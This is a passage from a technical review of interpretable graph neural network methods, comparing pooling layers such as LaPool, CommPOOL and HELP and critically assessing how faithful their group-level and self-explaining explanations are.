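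| GIN without a pooling layer | 99.4 | 31.8 | 0.876 |
| DiffPool | 98.0 | 48.6 | 0.799 |
| Graph U-Net | 95.5 | 37.6 | 0.879 |
| LaPool | 99.0 | 78.6 | 0.906 |

LaPool's lead on the alerts is far larger than the variation between data splits. But the experiment did not include a version with randomly chosen centroids, so it does not show how much of the lead comes from sensible groups.

The last column is Noutahi and colleagues' interpretability score. They trained networks to detect three small rings that indicate toxicity and computed integrated gradients for every atom. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve for ranking the ring's atoms above the rest, where 1 is perfect. It evaluates explanations of the label, not the groups. Graph U-Net came second even though it usually broke the molecule into disconnected pieces, and the GIN, which has no groups, was only 0.03 behind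 LaPool. Integrated gradients also assign no importance to the choice of centroids, because that choice is all-or-nothing.

The evidence for the groups themselves is five drawings. LaPool's smaller graphs look like skeletons of the molecules, while DiffPool gives the same assignment to symmetric parts that are far apart. LaPool fails in one drawing, where a region of the molecule has no centroid and its atoms are spread over several distant groups. This can happen because two equivalent neighbouring atoms have equal values of s, so neither exceeds the other and the selection rule makes neither a centroid.

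### Communities found without labels: CommPOOL

In *CommPOOL*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) argue that an interpretable pooling method has to make clear how it finds the structure of the graph, how it shrinks the graph while preserving that structure, and what the smaller graph consists of.

CommPOOL finds the structure by clustering. It trains a variational graph autoencoder, a network that learns node embeddings from which it can reconstruct the graph's edges. Partitioning around medoids then picks a set number of nodes as community centres, assigns every other node to the centre with the closest embedding, and swaps centres for other nodes as long as this lowers the total distance. To shrink the graph, CommPOOL keeps only the centres and the original edges between them, and adds to each centre's vector the vectors of its members, each divided by the member's distance from the centre.

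These steps are easy to follow, but two of them can cause problems. Dividing by distance gives a member at distance 0.1 ten times the weight of one at distance 1, so near-duplicates of the centre can dominate the community's vector. Two centres also rarely share an edge, so the smaller graph can become disconnected, as it can with TopKPool.

Tang and colleagues tested CommPOOL on 900 generated graphs, each with four known communities of about six nodes. They compared the communities it found with the true ones by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated groupings, and the average was 0.952. This is much stronger evidence than a coloured plot, but the test was probably easier than real use. Splitting 24 nodes evenly into ten groups could score at most about 0.78, so the algorithm must have had roughly the right number of communities. In the classification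 experiments, Tang and colleagues set the number to 40%, 50% or 60% of the nodes, which gives groups of about two atoms on average, which few people would call communities.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the chosen centres with random ones, still assigning every other node to the closest centre. Accuracy fell from 74.7% to 64.9% on PROTEINS, from 86.0% to 81.5% on BZR (a set of 405 molecules), and from 80.1% to 70.3% on the simulated graphs. Good centres therefore help, although the drop was smaller than they had expected. With random centres, CommPOOL was still more accurate than DiffPool on BZR and the simulated graphs.

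The labels train only the final classifier and do not affect how the communities form. This makes the grouping easy to explain, since a node joins the community whose centre is closest to its embedding, but it also means nothing pushes the communities towards the parts of the graph that determine the label.

### The same concept in many graphs: HELP

A readable group in one molecule is more useful if the same name applies to similar groups in other molecules. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* proposes a layer, HELP, that groups nodes across graphs:

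1. Run several message-passing layers on every graph in the batch (the set of graphs that the network processes together).
2. Cluster the embeddings of all nodes in the batch with k-means. Each cluster is a concept, a group of similar subgraphs that the network treats alike.
3. Within each graph, merge connected nodes that belong to the same cluster.
4. Give each merged node the average of its members' vectors, and keep the edges between merged nodes.
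5. Repeat on the smaller graphs, then apply a final GNN and a readout.

Suppose a path a–b–c–d has embeddings 4, 5, 9 and 4, and k-means puts a, b and d in one cluster and c in another. HELP merges a and b into a supernode with embedding 4.5 but keeps d separate, because c lies between d and the other two. The two clusters therefore produce three supernodes. In the same way, two NO₂ groups at opposite ends of a molecule become two supernodes with the same concept, instead of being mixed as in DiffPool.

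Since k-means runs on a batch, a molecule's groups can depend on the other molecules in the batch. If a concept is missing from a batch, k-means splits another concept to reach the required number of clusters. HELP counters this by merging cluster centres that lie close together. For an explanation, computing the centres once on the training set and keeping them fixed is safer.

Gradients pass through the averaged vectors but not through the choice of clusters, so training improves the embeddings for the current grouping without directly optimising the grouping. A version that estimated the missing gradient by adding small random changes to the embeddings took about 9.5 times as long per epoch and performed almost the same.

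#### Completeness and conformity

*Everybody Needs a Little HELP* evaluates concepts with two measures. Concept completeness is the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts a graph's class using only the list of concepts in it. Concept conformity is the share of a concept's subgraphs whose shape accounts for at least 10% of its subgraphs. If a concept contains 100 subgraphs, of which 60 are NO₂ groups, 25 are NH₂ groups and 15 all have different shapes, its conformity is 85%. A layer's conformity is the average over its concepts.

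The table compares HELP with three alternatives on Mutagenicity and on BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain. ASAP is another pooling layer. GCExplainer is a post-hoc method that finds concepts by clustering the node embeddings of a trained network, which is a GCN in this comparison. For HELP and DiffPool, completeness and conformity describe the first pooling layer. All values are percentages.

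| Method | Mutagenicity: accuracy | Completeness | Conformity | BBBP: accuracy | Completeness | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 77.0 | 73.7 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| DiffPool | 78.7 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 82.0 | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| ASAP | 76.2 | – | – | 85.2 | – | – |
| GCN with GCExplainer | 80.5 | 77.5 | 16.5 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 5.8 |
| Node features only | – | 62.1 | – | – | 79.4 | – |

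HELP's concepts are far more uniform than those of the other methods. GCExplainer's concepts predict the class slightly better, which the paper attributes to their coming from the last layer. Part of the gap in conformity probably arises because HELP marks exactly which nodes belong to a concept, whereas GCExplainer does not and so counts whole neighbourhoods, which come in many more shapes.

Layers that hardly group anything also tend to score well on conformity. Single atoms come in only a few types, so a concept made of single atoms will almost always score well. Several of the concepts the paper names for BBBP are single oxygen or nitrogen atoms. On that dataset, HELP's completeness is only 1.4 points above that of a decision tree that uses the atoms' features without any graph. The paper sensibly recommends reporting this baseline.

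Neither measure shows whether a network has solved its task sensibly. On a synthetic dataset where the network has to tell one ring from two, HELP classified every graph correctly, but its completeness was 52.3% and its conformity 0%. The best strategy there is to give every ring the same concept, and both measures give that strategy a low score.

The concepts HELP found on Mutagenicity include the NO₂ group and aromatic rings, in line with the chemistry. On Reddit-Binary, they include hubs and tree-like structures. HELP's accuracy was 3.5 points below the GCN's on Mutagenicity and 5.2 points below DiffPool's on Reddit-Binary, but level with the best method's on BBBP.

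### Groups fixed before training

Another way to get readable groups is to compute them with an existing algorithm instead of learning them. In its study of tumours, *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* uses a network of 14,133 genes, with edges between genes whose proteins interact. The clustering algorithm visits the genes in random order and pairs each with the unpaired neighbour that shares its strongest edge. Seven rounds of pairing leave 111 supernodes of about 128 genes each.

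When the study tested one to six coarsening layers, the F1 score for telling tumours from normal tissue was highest with one layer, at 0.978, and tended to fall as layers were added. An ordinary neural network without a graph scored 0.972, which was not significantly lower. The study still chose to explain a network with all seven rounds of coarsening, which was 99.3% accurate, because clusters of 128 genes are a convenient size for comparison with known biological processes.

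The study computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each supernode's embedding. The same few supernodes ranked highest for almost all samples, and their genes overlapped with known processes much more than random genes would. One cluster contained 49 times as many genes for assembling the mitochondrial respiratory chain as expected by chance.

This overlap is weak evidence about the classifier. The clusters group genes whose proteins interact, and such genes often take part in the same process, so supernodes that the classifier ignores may overlap with known processes just as strongly. Comparing the top four supernodes with the other 107 would show whether the important ones overlap more. The study notes that most clusters match several processes and that a few genes may account for a cluster's importance. It also notes that message passing brings in information from other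 clusters, so a supernode's importance may come partly from its neighbours. It suggests learning a weight for each edge, which training could push towards zero if the neighbours do not matter.

#### From supernodes back to instructions

Fixed groups also let one trace an important supernode back to its members. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) do this for malware in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*. They use a standard reduction algorithm to shrink a program's control flow graph, whose nodes are blocks of machine instructions. They train a GCN on the smaller graphs and use integrated gradients to find the most important 10% of nodes. They then replace these nodes with the individual instructions they contain, train a second GCN on the instruction graphs, and explain its predictions too.

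Shrinking the graphs mostly made the first network's explanations worse. The characterization score, which combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, was 0.724 without coarsening. With one reduction algorithm, it rose to 0.770 when the graphs lost a quarter of their nodes but fell to 0.634 when they lost three quarters. The other algorithm lowered the score at every level. Higgins and colleagues explain that the algorithms merge nodes by structure, so important and unimportant blocks end up in the same supernode, where no explainer can separate them. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 92.3% in the best case, but the published rates are consistent with a test set of 142 programs, so the gain is three programs.

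The instruction-level explanation describes the second network, not the detector that flagged the program. It is also weak by the usual standard: in the best-rated configuration, removing the highlighted instructions changed the second network's answer for only 3% of programs. Higgins and colleagues see this as a strength of their method, reasoning that the first step has already isolated the decisive part and little remains to single out. A simpler reading is that the highlighted instructions were not needed for the prediction.

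### Explaining an ordinary network in groups

Explanations can use groups even when the network has no pooling layers. In *Stratified GNN Explanations through Sufficient Expansion* (AAAI 2024), Ji, Shi and colleagues let the user supply the groups, such as a molecule's functional groups. Their method, STFExplainer, combines the trained network's node embeddings into one vector per group and scores the edges between groups with a small neural network, much as PGExplainer scores ordinary edges. It then selects the best groups and connections, restores every original node and edge inside them, and runs the unchanged network on the result.

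Ji and colleagues call this last step sufficient expansion. Restoring only some of a group's nodes would test something other than the group. When they kept 80% of the nodes, the mutual information with the prediction changed more than twofold in two of three settings.

They report average gains over the best alternative of 11% on real data and 8% on synthetic data. The real data consist of mutagenic molecules and of crystals whose electronic band gap the network predicts. On the molecules, a significance test found no difference between STFExplainer and plain gradients. On the crystals, STFExplainer was significantly better than gradients, but PGM-Explainer scored higher still. The 8% on synthetic data is the average of a 16% gain in recovering the correct edges (66.6% against 56.0% for the next best method) and no gain in fidelity, where all methods had perfect scores.

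STFExplainer can only explain a prediction in terms of the groups it receives. If a network relies on a single bond inside a group, the explanation will contain the whole group, and a reader will not learn that one bond was enough.

### When the classifier does not use what people read

All of these designs assume that if people can read the groups, they can read the decision. But the classifier's input is the supernode's vector, which can contain information from outside the group. In the path a–b–c, merging b and c by averaging gives (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, of which 0.5 comes from a's feature, since b had already received a message from a. With several message-passing layers before pooling, a supernode that people read as "NO₂" may also encode which ring the group is attached to.

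Completeness measures how well a new decision tree, trained on the true labels, can predict the class from the concepts. High completeness shows that the concepts contain enough information to predict the class, but the network may base its own predictions on something else.

Research on self-explaining GNNs gives further reasons for doubt. In most of these networks, one part selects or weights the edges of the input, and the other classifies the graph from that selection, which serves as the explanation. Node-dropping layers are built similarly, except that the nodes they keep also carry information from the dropped ones.

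#### Explanations that do not identify the rule

Azzolin and colleagues analysed what such networks learn to select. In the ideal case of perfect accuracy and all-or-nothing selection, the common training objectives are best met by selecting the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. A user who sees only these subgraphs may be unable to tell which rule the network follows. For example, one classifier might accept any graph with at least one edge, and another any graph without isolated nodes. For every graph that both accept, a single edge is a smallest explanation for either classifier.

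The result is more favourable when the label depends on whether a motif is present, because the smallest subgraph is then guaranteed to be enough to determine the label, whatever else the graph contains. Azzolin and colleagues therefore keep the subgraph part for motifs and add a simple linear rule on the sum of the node features for everything else. The model learns during training how much each part contributes.

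On a task that requires both a cycle and at least two red nodes, the combined network used both parts. Its accuracy on graphs unlike the training data rose from 55% to 93% in one test and from 75% to 98% in another. On a motif task, accuracy rose from 65% to 82% under one kind of change from the training data but fell from 62% to 43% under another. On real datasets, the combined networks were about as accurate as the originals. The same idea could help with pooling, because a rule such as "more red nodes than blue ones" can't be expressed naturally as a set of groups.

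#### Explanations that change when repeated

If a selection contains the evidence, feeding it back into the same network should produce the same selection. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, studied why this often fails. The network computes each edge's score from node embeddings, which depend on messages from surrounding edges. When the first selection weakens some edges, the embeddings change, and so do the scores. On BA-2Motifs, the motif's edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some other edges changed a lot.

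Tai and colleagues propose that the network gives some edges a stable high or low score, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. Increasing the size penalty at first pushes unimportant edges towards stable low scores. When the penalty became too strong in their experiment, even the scores of the motif's edges began to depend on their surroundings, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%.

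Their remedy is to run the network twice and lower the score of every edge that changed:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁),

where m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores in the two runs and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that goes from 0.8 to 0.3 ends at 0.4, while one that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and moves ahead of it. Across four types of network and four datasets, the corrected scores matched the known correct edges better in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 points of AUC, for 4% to 6% more computing time. Averaging the explanations of five separately trained networks is another remedy and can be combined with this one, but it adds about 400%.

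The effect on Fidelity− was mixed. For an attention network on Mutagenicity, Fidelity− worsened from 0.37% to 1.22%, even though the edges agreed better with the chemistry. The correction can therefore make an explanation look more plausible without making it more faithful to the network.

Explanations of whole classes have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues examined ProtGNN and PGIB, two self-explaining networks that learn typical subgraphs for each class. They found that these subgraphs did not explain the classes faithfully, because removing them did not change the predictions substantially. They propose GraphOracle, which classifies graphs by their similarity to class subgraphs.

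We can test a layer such as HELP directly by replacing each supernode's vector with the average vector of its concept and running the rest of the network. If the predicted labels stay the same, the concepts contain everything the classifier needed from that layer, so a person reading them sees the actual basis of the decision. If the labels change, the classifier relies on differences between supernodes assigned to the same concept.
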